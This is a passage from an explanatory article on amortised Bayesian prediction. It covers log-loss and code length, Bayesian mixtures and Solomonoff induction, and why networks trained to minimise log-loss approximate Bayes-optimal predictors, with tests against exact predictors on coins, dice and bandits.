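# Amortised Bayesian prediction: log-loss training as an approximation to universal induction

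## Sequence prediction, Bayesian mixtures and Solomonoff induction

Amortised Bayesian prediction is an account of what a neural network learns from training to predict the next symbol in many kinds of sequence. According to this account, the trained network approximates the predictions of a Bayesian statistician who knows how common each kind of sequence was in training and updates on the symbols so far. Calculating these predictions exactly can be very slow, but training does most of the computation in advance, hence "amortised". If the training sequences came from every possible computer program, with short programs more common than long ones, the statistician's predictions would be those of Solomonoff induction, a theoretical method Ray Solomonoff proposed in 1964. *Algorithmic Compression via Pretrained Neural Networks* (2026), a review from Google DeepMind and the Australian National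 University, applies the account to large language models. The underlying mathematics is older than these networks and holds for any kind of predictor.

### Log-loss and code length

A sequence predictor is a rule that gives a probability for each possible next symbol, given the symbols so far. For example, a forecaster might use the weather up to today to give the chance of rain tomorrow. If h is the symbols so far and a is a possible next symbol, then ρ(a | h) is the probability that predictor ρ gives to a. The probability of a whole sequence x, written ρ(x), is the product of the probabilities ρ gives to each symbol in x, given the symbols before it.

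The usual score for a predictor is its log-loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to each symbol that occurred, summed over the sequence. Logarithms to base 2 give the loss in bits. A symbol given probability 1/2 adds one bit, a symbol given probability 1/8 adds three, and a symbol given probability 1 adds nothing. If the predictor gave probability zero to a symbol that occurred, the loss is infinite. Since the logarithm of a product is a sum of logarithms, the total loss on x is −log₂ ρ(x).

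The log-loss −log₂ ρ(x) is also approximately the length in bits of x after compression. Arithmetic coding, a standard compression method, starts with the interval from 0 to 1 and divides it into one piece for each possible first symbol, with widths proportional to the predictor's probabilities. It keeps the piece for the actual first symbol, divides that piece in the same way for the second symbol, and so on. The final interval has width ρ(x). The sender identifies it by transmitting a binary fraction inside it, which takes about −log₂ ρ(x) digits. A receiver with the same predictor repeats the divisions and recovers x. Rounding and marking the end of the message add a small constant to the length. So a predictor with lower log-loss is a better compressor, and vice versa.

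If the sequences come from a true source μ, the predictor with the lowest average log-loss is μ itself, and its average loss is the entropy of the source. Any other predictor's average loss is higher by the KL divergence from μ to that predictor. For example, a coin that lands 1 nine times in ten has an entropy of 0.47 bits per toss. A predictor that gives each outcome probability 1/2 loses exactly one bit per toss, so the divergence is 0.53 bits per toss.

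### The Bayesian mixture

In most problems nobody knows μ. A Bayesian draws up a list of sources it might be, gives each source ν a prior weight w(ν), with weights that add up to one, and predicts with the weighted average:

ξ(x) = Σ w(ν) ν(x), summed over all sources ν on the list.

This average ξ is the Bayesian mixture. Its next-symbol probabilities ξ(a | h), called the posterior predictive, are also an average over the sources, but with updated weights. After the symbols h, the weight of ν is w(ν)ν(h)/ξ(h), by Bayes' rule. The update shifts weight toward the sources that gave h a higher probability.

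One example is a Bayesian mixture of two coins, each with prior weight 1/2. The first coin lands 1 with probability 0.5 and the second with probability 0.9. The data are 1111.

| Symbols so far | Posterior weight of the 0.9 coin | Probability of a 1 next | Loss if a 1 follows (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0.500 | 0.700 | 0.515 |
| 1 | 0.643 | 0.757 | 0.401 |
| 11 | 0.764 | 0.806 | 0.312 |
| 111 | 0.854 | 0.841 | 0.249 |
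| 1111 | 0.913 | 0.865 | 0.209 |

The losses on the four symbols add up to 1.48 bits. Someone who knew from the start that the coin was the 0.9 one would have lost 0.61 bits. The difference, about 0.87 bits, is the mixture's regret, which is its log-loss minus that of the true source.

There is a ceiling on this regret, and the proof takes two lines. ξ(x) is a sum of terms none of which is negative, and one of them is w(μ)μ(x), so

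ξ(x) ≥ w(μ) μ(x).

Taking the negative logarithm of both sides gives −log₂ ξ(x) ≤ −log₂ μ(x) + log₂ 1/w(μ), so the regret is at most log₂ 1/w(μ). For the coins, w(μ) is 1/2 and the bound is one bit. The exact regret is the logarithm of the ratio of posterior to prior weight, here log₂(0.913/0.5), and it approaches one bit as the posterior weight approaches one.

Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff induction*, stresses that this bound holds on every individual sequence, even if no source on the list generated the data. If each source is treated as a predictor, the mixture's total loss exceeds that of the best one by at most a fixed number of bits. If the data did come from μ, the expected KL divergences from μ to ξ at the individual steps also add up to at most log₂ 1/w(μ), however long the sequence. With 1,024 equally weighted sources, this limit is ten bits, or an average of a hundredth of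 a bit per symbol over a thousand symbols.

A long list of sources therefore loosens the bound only slightly, and it does so because each added source takes weight from the rest. The argument also needs the true source to have positive weight. This condition fails for a coin whose bias could be any number between 0 and 1, since under a smooth prior no single bias has positive probability. In *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction*, Rathmanner and Hutter (2011) explain that the mixture still does nearly as well as the sources close to the true one, but the bound gains an extra term that grows with the logarithm of the sequence length.

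### Kolmogorov complexity and the Solomonoff prior

Solomonoff proposed a way to choose the list and the weights when almost nothing is known about the data. He included every source that a computer can simulate and gave more weight to sources with shorter programs. The weights cannot all be equal because the list is infinite.

Making this exact requires a standard computer. A Turing machine, which Alan Turing described in 1936, is a finite table of rules for reading and writing symbols on an unlimited tape. A universal machine is a Turing machine that can take a description of any other as input and reproduce its output. Given a universal machine U, the Kolmogorov complexity K(x) of a string x is the length in bits of the shortest program that makes U print x. Rathmanner and Hutter compare a row of one thousand 9s with a random thousand-digit number. A one-line loop prints the 9s, but the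 shortest program for the random number normally has to contain all its digits.

A source μ also has a complexity, K(μ), which is the length of the shortest program that computes its probabilities. K(μ) is small for a fair coin and large for a coin whose bias has a thousand patternless decimals, because the program has to include them. Solomonoff, Andrey Kolmogorov and Gregory Chaitin arrived at this measure independently in the 1960s.

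The Solomonoff prior comes from running U on random input. Toss a fair coin for each bit of the input tape and let M(x) be the probability that the output begins with x. The chance that the tosses spell out a particular program of ℓ bits is 2^−ℓ, so

M(x) = Σ 2^−length(p), summed over the programs p whose output begins with x.

The sum includes only minimal programs, those that would no longer print x without their last bit, to avoid double counting. Each extra bit halves a program's contribution, so short programs dominate the sum and a string with a short program has a high probability. As with any predictor, the probability of the next symbol is a ratio, M(a | h) = M(ha)/M(h).

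M is also a Bayesian mixture, though the definition does not look like one. Imagine that the first K(μ) tosses happen to spell out a program that simulates μ, and that this program uses the remaining tosses as its source of chance. The first event has probability 2^−K(μ), and given that event the output begins with x with probability μ(x). Hence, up to a constant factor,

M(x) ≥ 2^−K(μ) μ(x).

This is the mixture inequality again, with 2^−K(μ) as the prior weight. *Algorithmic Complexity Bounds on Future Prediction Errors* (Chernov, Hutter and Schmidhuber, 2007) explains that M agrees, up to such a factor, with an explicit mixture that gives each source the weight 2^−K. These weights sum to at most one because the programs are self-delimiting, meaning that no valid program is the beginning of another.

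Some programs print x and then run forever without printing anything more, so M(x0) and M(x1) can add up to less than M(x). This makes M a semimeasure rather than a probability measure, and the exact statements have to account for the difference. Solomonoff's 1964 presentation was not fully rigorous, and Leonid Levin, a student of Kolmogorov, supplied the semimeasure framework in 1970 and 1971.

### The convergence theorem

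Solomonoff proved the central result in 1978. Let μ be any source whose probabilities a program can compute. Then

Σₜ E [ Σₐ ( M(a | h) − μ(a | h) )² ] ≤ K(μ) ln 2,

where h stands for the first t − 1 symbols, a runs over the possible next symbols, and E is the average over sequences from μ. The outer sum has infinitely many terms, one for each step. The proof adds little to the mixture argument. By the inequality above, the expected regret of M is at most K(μ) bits. This regret splits into KL divergences at the individual steps, and the squared distance between two distributions is never larger than their KL divergence in natural units. The factor ln 2, about 0.69, converts bits into those units.

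Versions of the theorem differ slightly. *Solomonoff induction of selected bits and online classification* (Bauwens and Kuznetsov, 2026) gives half this figure for binary sequences because it counts the error on only one of the two symbols. It also writes out the additive constant that depends on the machine. Solomonoff worked with bits, and Hutter extended the result to any finite alphabet and to mixtures over other classes of sources in *Convergence and Error Bounds for Universal Prediction of Nonbinary Sequences*.

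Because the infinite sum of M's expected squared errors has a finite bound, the expected squared error can exceed any fixed positive level at only finitely many steps. For example, if the shortest program for μ has 1,000 bits, about the length of two lines of text, the bound is 693. The expected squared error can then exceed 0.01 at no more than about 69,300 steps. The theorem requires only that some program computes the probabilities, so the symbols can depend on one another and the source can change over time.

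M makes a limited number of mistakes on a deterministic sequence, one that a program prints without any randomness. Here μ gives the sequence probability one, so M's total log-loss over the whole infinite sequence is at most K(μ) bits. Call the symbol to which M gives the highest probability its best guess. Whenever the best guess is wrong, the symbol that occurred had a probability of at most 1/2, so it added at least one bit to the log-loss. M therefore makes at most about K(μ) wrong guesses. If a 1,000-bit program prints the binary digits of π, M guesses at most roughly 1,000 of those digits wrong, even though the digits look random.

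No predictor could do much better on every sequence. For any prediction rule, we can build a string of k bits by taking the opposite of the rule's best guess at each step, so that the rule gets every bit wrong. If we continue that string with zeros forever, the resulting sequence has a program only slightly longer than k bits.

Random sources need a different comparison, because even someone who knows that a coin is fair guesses wrong half the time. In *New Error Bounds for Solomonoff Prediction*, Hutter showed that Solomonoff's scheme makes finitely many errors whenever a predictor that knows the true source does. When that predictor makes infinitely many errors, a version of the scheme that always makes a definite guess makes at most as many errors as any other predictor, plus a square-root term.

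The guarantee limits the total error but not when the errors occur. After a run of n ones, M gives a zero a probability of about 2^−K(n), which depends on how simple the number n is. Rathmanner and Hutter point out the odd consequence that a zero is more probable after 1,000,000 ones than after 982,093, though the probability is negligible in both cases. The theorem also limits only the average error, so the error on an unlucky sequence can be larger. *Concentration and Confidence for Discrete Bayesian Sequence Predictors* (2013) shows that, for Bayesian mixtures in general, the total KL divergence is no more than about 17 times the usual bound plus a constant, with probability at least 99 per cent. A cruder argument gives a factor of 100.

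When each symbol carries a lot of information, the bound can be far too pessimistic. Chernov and colleagues give the example of a sequence that repeats one random colour picture of 512 by 512 pixels, with each picture treated as a single symbol. K(μ) is then about 6.3 million bits, yet any sensible predictor would learn to predict the picture after seeing it a few times. They prove a second bound, on the errors still to come after the first n symbols, h. Up to a constant, it is (K(μ | h) + K(n)) ln 2, where K(μ | h) is the length of the shortest program for μ that may consult h. After one picture this is close to zero. The bound on the remaining error therefore falls as soon as the data reveal the source, however complex the source is.

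K(μ) covers everything in the sequence, including parts that nobody wants to predict. In a stream of films, each followed by a label for black-and-white or colour, the labelling rule is simple but the source of the films is not. Bauwens and Kuznetsov show that if a program of k bits computes the labels within a fixed time limit, the squared errors on the labels add up to at most a polynomial in k, however complicated the films are. The sum of the unsquared errors can grow without limit, though very slowly. A simple rule amid complex data therefore still has a guarantee, but a weaker one than the 1978 theorem gives for a whole sequence.

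### Incomputability and the choice of machine

No program can compute M. One can run all programs in parallel and add 2^−ℓ to a running total each time a program of ℓ bits prints something that begins with x. The total rises towards M(x), but no one can tell how far it still has to rise, because a program that has printed nothing so far may yet print x. The next-symbol probabilities are harder to approximate because they are ratios of two such totals, so the estimates can fall as well as rise. Sterkenburg gives a short proof that no procedure approaches them steadily from below. Any predictor that can be run, including a neural network, therefore lacks part of the guarantee.

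The other difficulty is that K and M depend on the universal machine U. Let V be another universal machine, and let c be the length of a program that makes U imitate V. By the invariance theorem, every string's complexity on U is at most c bits more than on V, because any program for V runs on U once the imitation program is put in front of it. For the same reason, the total log-loss of the U version of M exceeds that of the V version by at most about c bits on any sequence. If c is 10,000 bits, this difference is negligible for a gigabyte file. For a sequence of 100 binary symbols, the bound is uninformative, because a predictor that gives each symbol probability 1/2 loses only 100 bits.

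The constant c also has no upper limit. For any string, however complex, some universal machine has it built in and prints it from a one-bit program. Rathmanner and Hutter consider such machines contrived and propose allowing only natural ones, meaning machines that a short program on an agreed reference machine can simulate. They concede that nobody has agreed on a reference machine and that choosing the most natural one would be circular. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) notes that Solomonoff induction succeeds in the long run even with a terrible choice of machine, but this doesn't help when there is little data.

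Sterkenburg takes the objection further. If one may choose the machine after seeing the sequence, he writes, the difference in complexity "can be literally anything". He also questions how much the preference for short programs contributes. Convergence follows from the inequality M(x) ≥ w(μ)μ(x), which holds for any prior that gives every computable source some positive weight, and the weights 2^−K only determine which sources have the small bounds. His strongest point is that, for any computable predictor, one can construct a universal machine and a limit on running time under which that predictor counts as an approximation of Solomonoff's. Whoever claims that a trained network approximates Solomonoff induction therefore has to name the machine beforehand and measure how far the network's predictions are from that machine's M, because otherwise the claim is true of every program that outputs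 probabilities.

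## Why the minimiser of log-loss is a Bayesian predictor

If a neural network is trained on sequences from many sources until its average log-loss is as low as possible, it makes the same predictions as the Bayesian mixture ξ, even though no training step applies Bayes' rule. Ortega, Wang and colleagues (2019) made this argument for networks with memory in *Meta-learning of Sequential Strategies*, but the information theory behind it is older.

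### The training loop

A source of sequences, such as a coin with a certain bias, is here a task. The task distribution consists of the probabilities w(ν) with which the tasks ν come up in training. Genewein, Ruoss and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning*, describe the training as a loop of four steps:

1. Reset the network's memory to a fixed starting state.
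2. Draw a task ν with probability w(ν).
3. Draw one or more sequences x from ν.
4. Compute the network's log-loss on x and change the weights slightly in the direction that reduces it.

This procedure is called memory-based meta-learning. The weights change slowly over many rounds but stay fixed within a single sequence, where the network adapts to the task only through its activations, the internal values it computes. The resulting improvement along the sequence is called in-context learning.

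When the tasks are coins, each round picks a bias, flips a coin with that bias a hundred times, gives the network the flips and discards the bias. The log-loss in step 4 is calculated from the flips and the network's probabilities, without using the bias.

Task ν comes up with probability w(ν) and then produces a given sequence x with probability ν(x). Summing over all tasks, x appears in training with probability Σ w(ν) ν(x), which is ξ(x). The training data therefore come from the Bayesian mixture, as Genewein, Delétang and colleagues (2023) point out in *Memory-Based Meta-Learning on Non-Stationary Distributions*. The sampling frequencies w become the prior because of how the sequences are generated, so nobody has to hold w as a belief.

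### The minimum of the expected loss

Let π be the network and L(π) its expected log-loss on a training sequence. Adding and subtracting log₂ ξ(x) gives

L(π) = E[ −log₂ π(x) ] = E[ −log₂ ξ(x) ] + E[ log₂ ξ(x)/π(x) ] = H(ξ) + KL(ξ‖π),

where E is the average over sequences from ξ. The entropy H(ξ) is the same whatever the network does, so training can only reduce the KL divergence from ξ to π.

By Gibbs' inequality, this divergence is never negative, and it is zero only if π = ξ. The proof uses the inequality ln z ≤ z − 1, which holds for every positive z, with equality only at z = 1. Setting z = π(x)/ξ(x) and averaging over ξ shows that −KL(ξ‖π), measured in nats, is at most Σ π(x) − Σ ξ(x), which is at most zero. So ξ is the only predictor that minimises expected loss.

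Like the log-loss, KL(ξ‖π) is a sum over positions. Each term is the expected divergence between ξ(· | h) and π(· | h), where h is the history before that position. So the minimiser has to match ξ after every history that can occur in training, including the empty one. Frequent histories have more weight in the sum than rare ones. Histories that can't occur have no weight, so the minimiser may predict anything after them.

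If a coin is equally likely to have probability 0.5 or 0.9 of landing 1, and it is flipped twice, the sequence 11 has probability 0.53, 10 and 01 have 0.17 each, and 00 has 0.13. The entropy of this mixture, ξ, is 1.7373 bits. A predictor that gives 1 a probability of 0.7 on both flips has an average log-loss of 1.7626 bits, and the difference of 0.0253 bits is its KL divergence from ξ. The whole difference comes from the second flip, because 0.7 is correct on the first flip, but on the second ξ gives 1 a probability of 0.757 after a 1 and 0.567 after a 0.

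### From inference to regression

The next-symbol probabilities of ξ are averages over the tasks, weighted by the posterior. A network that matches ξ therefore predicts as if it had a posterior over tasks, although it never received a task as input or as a training label. The task must be withheld, because if every sequence came with the bias of its coin, the best prediction for a 0.9 coin would be 0.9 from the first flip, and inferring the bias from the flips would not improve the network's predictions.

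If a coin's bias follows the Beta(½,½) distribution, a standard prior that puts extra weight near 0 and 1, the posterior predictive is the KT estimator, which Krichevsky and Trofimov published in 1981. After n flips with c ones, the probability that the next flip is a one is (c + ½)/(n + 1). After 7 ones in 10 flips, it is 7.5/11, or about 0.682.

The same number is a frequency in the training data. Among a million training sequences, about 545 begin with the ten flips 1101110110. These sequences come from coins of many different biases, and about 372 of the 545 continue with a 1, a share of 0.682. If the network gives the next 1 probability q after these ten flips, and a share f of the continuations are ones, its average loss on them is −f log₂ q − (1 − f) log₂(1 − q), which is lowest at q = f. Fitting the observed continuations therefore gives the Bayesian answer. Ortega and colleagues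 describe this as turning inference into regression, which means fitting a function that predicts outputs from inputs. In their account, the samples already reflect Bayes' rule, because the tasks that produced a given history appear among its continuations in proportion to their posterior probabilities.

A table with 1,024 rows could replace the network for ten flips, but a hundred flips would require about 10³⁰ rows, and almost none of those histories would occur in training. The theorem gives the right output for each history, but it doesn't guarantee that a network fitted to some histories will generalise to the rest.

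### What "amortised" means

A predictor is amortised if training fixes its weights before the sequence arrives and the resulting function takes any history h and returns an approximation of ξ(· | h). The term comes from accounting, where it means spreading a one-off cost over many uses. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on deep learning theory, uses the term for such predictors and adds that the forward pass, a single run of the network on its input, approximates only the input-output map that Bayes' rule defines. The network need not contain a list of tasks or posterior weights.

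Exact Bayesian computation applies the rule to each new sequence. For coins of fixed bias, this takes two counters, so amortising it saves no computation. If the bias may change at unknown moments, the amount of computation grows quickly. A sequence of n flips can be divided into segments in 2^(n−1) ways, and the exact mixture has to average over the divisions that its prior allows. Genewein and colleagues used two priors for which clever algorithms make this sum manageable, but no such algorithm is known for most task distributions.

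The usual approximations must be computed again for each dataset. Markov chain Monte Carlo draws a long series of samples from the posterior. Variational inference searches a simple family of distributions, such as the normal ones, for the member closest to the posterior. As *Generative Flow Networks* (2025) explains, each new observation then requires solving a new optimisation problem. Variational inference also usually minimises the KL divergence in the other direction, from the approximation to the exact posterior. This divergence can be small even when a simple approximation covers one peak of the posterior and misses another. Log-loss penalises such omissions, because a predictor incurs a large loss when something happens to which it gave almost no probability.

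Some variational methods are also amortised. A variational autoencoder, for example, trains one network to produce the approximate posterior for any observation. *Iterative Amortized Inference* (2025) distinguishes this from amortising over whole datasets or tasks, which is closer to the case here because the input is an entire history. A sequence predictor also differs in its output, as it returns only the probabilities of the next symbol, not the posterior over tasks.

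*Meta-Amortized Variational Inference and Learning* (2019) uses "amortisation gap" in an older sense, for the loss from sharing one set of parameters across all examples instead of optimising separately for each one. In sequence prediction, the term means KL(ξ‖π), the expected extra log-loss of the trained network over the exact mixture.

Amortised prediction also differs from inferring a posterior over the network's own weights. In *Transformers Can Do Bayesian Inference* (2021), Müller, Hollmann and colleagues generated artificial datasets from small neural networks with random weights, then trained a transformer to predict a missing output in such a dataset from the other examples. The trained transformer's predictions reflect uncertainty about the small networks' weights, but its own weights have a single fixed setting. Whether training resembles inference over a network's weights is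 a separate question.

In another experiment, Müller and colleagues trained a transformer on smooth random functions whose smoothness also varied randomly. It made predictions 1,000 to 8,000 times faster than a leading Monte Carlo sampler. These figures exclude training time, so amortisation saves time overall only if many datasets share one prior. Training also requires only a program that draws samples from the prior, whereas Monte Carlo and variational methods need to evaluate probability densities.

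### Why the network needs memory

A memoryless predictor can use different probabilities at different positions, but they can't depend on the earlier symbols. Genewein and colleagues (2023) prove that if a class contains two tasks whose average next-symbol probabilities do not approach each other, no memoryless predictor, however large, converges to the Bayesian mixture ξ on every task in the class.

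The 0.5 and 0.9 coins illustrate the proof. By the convergence theorem for Bayesian mixtures, the mixture's probability of a 1 converges to 0.5 on flips of the 0.5 coin and to 0.9 on flips of the 0.9 coin. A memoryless predictor gives the same probability of a 1 on the thousandth flip whichever coin produced it, so that probability can't be close to both 0.5 and 0.9.

The best such predictor for these coins gives 1 a probability of 0.7 on every flip and loses an average of 881 bits over a thousand flips. The mixture loses at most 736 bits, and at most one of those is due to not knowing at the start which coin is being flipped. The theorem extends to predictors that use only the last k symbols, for any fixed k, though Genewein and colleagues expect a longer window to give a much better approximation.

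The memory only needs to hold a sufficient statistic, a summary of the history that keeps everything relevant to the prediction. For a coin of fixed bias, the numbers of ones and zeros are enough, so the 1,024 possible histories of ten flips reduce to 11 cases. Ortega and colleagues looked for this summary in a small recurrent network, which passes a memory state from each step to the next. They trained it on 100,000 sequences of ten flips and plotted its memory states. The states formed a grid much like the one the two counts would produce, with histories such as 10 and 01 leading to almost the same point.

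The loss does not require such a compact summary, and Ortega and colleagues note that networks trained from different random starting weights can learn different summaries. Other task distributions do not allow one this compact. In the worst case, no two histories are equivalent, and the number of distinct predictions the network has to learn grows exponentially with sequence length.

### The conditions

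The identity L(π) = H(ξ) + KL(ξ‖π) holds for every predictor π. We need three further conditions to conclude from it that a particular trained network predicts like ξ.

The minimiser of log-loss is ξ only if some setting of the network's weights computes ξ, a condition called realisability. If none does, the setting with the smallest KL(ξ‖π) has the lowest loss, but its predictions may still be far from ξ's after rare histories. Ortega and colleagues also use "realisability" to mean that the true source is among the hypotheses. The regret bound for Bayesian mixtures needs this second condition, but the KL argument doesn't. A network can match ξ perfectly and still predict badly on data from a source outside the task distribution.

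The theorem describes the global minimum of the loss, which training must then find. Gradient descent only takes small steps downhill from wherever it starts, so it may not reach that minimum. Ortega and colleagues call the assumption that it does "very strong".

The loss must be the true expectation over the task distribution, but in practice it is an average over a finite sample. If training reuses N fixed sequences, the KL argument still holds, but for the distribution of those sequences rather than the task distribution. The unrestricted minimiser gives probability 1/N to each distinct training sequence and zero to everything else. With sequences of a hundred flips, most become unique long before they end, and from that point this minimiser predicts the stored continuation with certainty. Drawing fresh sequences in every round avoids the problem, but a fixed collection of text doesn't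 allow this. A large sample can also contain few tasks, so *From Approximation to Emergence* treats generalising to new prompts and generalising to new tasks as different problems.

Ortega and colleagues show that the loop can work without anyone drawing the tasks, because tasks can arise within a single endless stream of data if the predictor has finitely many memory states. At least one of those states must then recur infinitely often. Cutting the stream each time it recurs gives sequences that all start from the same memory state, as in step 1 of the loop. The hidden condition of the source at each cut acts as the task. The drawback is that we don't choose these tasks, so we don't control what the network learns to infer.

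### Neural processes and hidden Markov mixtures

Similar training schemes appeared before the 2019 report. In *Conditional Neural Processes*, Garnelo, Rosenbaum and colleagues (2018) trained networks on functions instead of sequences. Each training step drew a new function and gave the network some of its input-output pairs. The network then predicted the function's outputs, and the loss was the negative logarithm of the probability it gave them. But Garnelo and colleagues warned that their networks "do not implement Bayesian inference directly" and that the predictions need not be consistent with any prior.

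The warning is compatible with the KL argument, which concerns the minimiser, not the network that training produces. Their standard network also fails the realisability condition in one respect, because it predicts each output separately and so can't express that two neighbouring outputs are likely to be too high together. A sequence predictor doesn't have this limitation, because it conditions each prediction on the earlier symbols, and the product of these predictions is a probability for the whole sequence.

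Müller and colleagues proved the dataset version of the theorem in 2021. Their loss equals the expected cross-entropy between the exact posterior predictive and the network's prediction, so if some setting of the weights gives the exact posterior predictive, the minimiser agrees with it wherever it is defined. *Position* (Müller, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) contrasts their method with neural processes, which learn from fixed real-world datasets. Their networks train only on artificial data from a chosen prior, so the Bayesian target is known in advance.

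Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021) applied the idea to language models in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*. Each of their tasks is a hidden Markov model, in which an unseen state changes at random from step to step and determines the probabilities of the next word. A hidden "concept" for each document sets how the states change. A model that fits such documents has to infer the concept from the text so far, and Xie and colleagues assume, without proof, that the fit is exact.

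Xie and colleagues ask what happens when the input does not look like a training document. Take a prompt that lists people with their nationalities and stops after "Marie Curie was". Biographies often go from a name to a nationality, but they rarely go from one person's nationality to another person's name. The prompt as a whole is therefore improbable under every concept. They prove that the predictions still become optimal as the number of examples grows, if the prompt's concept is among those in training and is distinguishable from the others. A concept is distinguishable if the evidence each example provides against every rival, measured in KL divergence, outweighs the distortion from the unnatural joins between examples.

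They also trained networks on artificial documents of this kind. Accuracy on prompts rose with the number of examples and with their length, in line with the theory. However, larger networks were more accurate on the prompts than smaller ones with the same pretraining loss. This difference could not arise if the networks fit the training distribution exactly, as the theory assumes. Real networks with equal loss on the training distribution can therefore behave differently on inputs that are rare in it.

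More recent theory allows for an inexact fit by adding an error term. *In-Context Learning Is Provably Bayesian Inference* (Wakayama and Suzuki, 2025) splits the expected squared error of any in-context predictor into two parts. The Bayes gap is the average squared distance between its predictions and those of the Bayesian predictor. The posterior variance is the uncertainty about the task that remains given the context. Only a longer context can reduce this variance, not a change to the network. The two parts play the same roles as KL(ξ‖π) and H(ξ) do for log-loss.

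### The charge of tautology

A sceptic can fairly say that all this follows from definitions. The data come from ξ, and log-loss is lowest for the distribution that produced the data, so ξ is the best predictor. Calling the result Bayesian seems to add little, since any distribution over sequences is trivially a mixture whose only component is itself, with weight one.

The proof is almost immediate. The theorem is useful because it identifies the target mixture before any training. For coins with the Beta(½,½) prior, the target after 7 ones in 10 flips is 0.682, compared with an observed frequency of 0.7 and a prediction of 0.667 under a uniform prior. If the tasks are linear functions with normally distributed coefficients and noise, *From Approximation to Emergence* shows that the target is ridge regression, a standard statistical method that shrinks its estimates towards zero. The shrinkage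 is greater when the tasks are noisier. The target is the same for a recurrent network and a transformer, so researchers can compute it and measure how far each network falls short, as experiments have since done. *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) evaluates any in-context learning algorithm by this shortfall, the Bayes gap.

The theorem also has testable consequences. If a network is trained on coins of every bias with equal probability, the posterior over biases has a single peak after any mixed run of flips. No prompt made of flips should therefore make the network predict as if the next coin were equally likely to be a 0.2 coin or a 0.8 coin. Genewein and colleagues (2025) tested this and also tried prompts made of arbitrary vectors, to which the theorem does not apply. The vector prompts improved the predictions, but neither kind of prompt made them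 optimal.

The sceptic has a better case when nobody knows the task distribution. The loss depends only on ξ, and different collections of tasks can add up to the same ξ. The predictions of a network that matches ξ therefore can't show that it infers one set of tasks rather than another. The posterior over tasks is one way of writing ξ, and it need not correspond to anything inside the network.

The argument also leaves open whether training reaches the target, and the loss may fall only slightly as the network approaches it. Suppose a network outputs 0.7 instead of 0.682 whenever the first ten flips contain seven ones, which happens in about 6.5 per cent of sequences with the Beta(½,½) prior. Each time, the error adds 0.0011 bits to the expected loss on the next flip, so correcting it would lower the expected loss by less than 0.0001 bits per sequence.

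## Tests against exact Bayesian predictors

For some task distributions, researchers can compute the Bayesian mixture ξ exactly and measure how close a trained network π comes to it. They draw new sequences from the training distribution, run both predictors on them and average the network's extra log-loss. This average estimates the amortisation gap, KL(ξ‖π). Some experiments instead report each predictor's regret relative to the true source, and the gap is then the difference between the two regrets.

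### Coins, dice and slot machines

*Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents* (Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues, 2020) compares trained networks with Bayes-optimal solutions on fourteen small problems. In ten of them, a network predicts each observation in a sequence of 20. The observations are coin flips, rolls of a three-sided die, random waiting times or noisy measurements of an unknown quantity. Each sequence comes from a new coin, die, rate or quantity, drawn from a prior for which Bayes' rule has a simple exact solution.

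The three coin problems differ only in the prior over the coin's bias: uniform, Beta(½,½), or Beta(1,5), which favours coins that rarely land 1. After three 1s in four flips, the exact probabilities of another 1 are 0.667, 0.7 and 0.4, respectively. A network that output the frequency of 1s so far would give 0.75 in every case, so networks can match the three targets only if training has built the prior into their weights.

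The networks were LSTMs, recurrent networks with learned gates that control what the memory keeps. For the prediction problems, each layer had 32 units. Three units would have been enough in principle, but in preliminary trials the smallest networks needed more training and converged less smoothly. For each of ten training runs per problem, Mikulik and colleagues summed the KL divergence over the 20 steps and averaged the total over 500 new sequences. They found the trained networks virtually indistinguishable from the exact predictors.

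They also trained networks without a memory state, which received only a window of recent observations. Short windows made the predictions much worse. With a window as long as the sequence, performance recovered almost completely on some problems, such as the dice. On others it stopped improving, even though the full window contains everything the exact predictor uses.

The other four problems are bandits, which model a gambler at a slot machine with two arms and unknown payouts. Each pull earns a reward but gives information about only one arm, so a good policy has to balance immediate reward against learning which arm is better. The Bayes-optimal policy calculates a Gittins index for each arm from its payouts so far and pulls the arm with the higher index. Here the networks had 256 units per layer and were trained by reinforcement learning, which adjusts the weights to increase reward instead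 of reducing log-loss. Several policies can be equally good, so Mikulik and colleagues compared total rewards instead of action probabilities. The networks again earned almost the same reward as the Bayes-optimal policy, though this measure can't detect differences between policies that earn equally well.

Mikulik and colleagues also followed ten training runs that started from different random weights. At regular intervals they measured how much each network's behaviour differed from that of the others and from the Bayes-optimal solution. The networks differed early in training, then all converged to Bayes-optimal behaviour, which they therefore call a fixed point of training. For prediction, the theory already implies that Bayes-optimal behaviour is a fixed point, because the expected loss has zero slope at its minimum, so gradient descent stays there. The experiment also showed that gradient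 descent got close to the minimum from all ten starting points, which is an assumption in the theory. But these are easy problems, in which two to four numbers summarise everything relevant in the history.

### Comparing internal states by simulation

Different computations can produce the same predictions, so Mikulik and colleagues also compared the internal states of the two predictors, using a test called simulation, adapted from theoretical computer science. They treated each predictor as a machine that moves to a new state with every observation. Machine A simulates machine B if a mapping from B's states to A's states preserves both the moves between states and the outputs. If A and B simulate each other, they are computationally equivalent.

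For a coin, the exact predictor's state is two counts, while the LSTM's is 64 numbers. Mikulik and colleagues reduced the trained LSTM's state to the same number of dimensions as the exact predictor's, keeping 88 to 97 per cent of the variance. They then used 500 sequences to train a small network to translate states. On another 500, they measured the error in the translated states and the difference in the resulting outputs.

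The exact predictor simulated the LSTM well, but when the LSTM simulated the exact predictor, the outputs were noticeably off on some problems. Mikulik and colleagues suggest that the LSTM keeps information it doesn't need. For example, the coin flips 101 and 011 give the exact predictor the same counts but may leave the LSTM in two different states, and no translation from the counts can recover both. The error may also come partly from the procedure, which fills the discarded dimensions of the LSTM's state with their average values and could produce a state that never occurs in normal use.

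The successful direction is weaker evidence than it seems, because once the outputs match, success requires only that the LSTM's state contain enough information to work out the counts. An untrained network can also meet that condition. On the bandit problems, Mikulik and colleagues found low state errors even before training. They attribute this to a "reservoir effect", in which a large random network maps almost every history to a different state and so stores the whole history by accident. The reverse direction is more informative because it tests what the network predicts when its state is replaced with one derived from the counts.

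### Hidden switches: partition tree weighting

Counts and running averages are no longer enough when the source changes at unknown times. In 2023, Genewein and colleagues tested networks on binary sequences of length 256 made of several segments. Each segment has its own coin bias, drawn from the Beta(½,½) distribution, and the boundaries between segments are unmarked. The exact predictors are the two efficient algorithms mentioned earlier, each for a different prior over the switch points.

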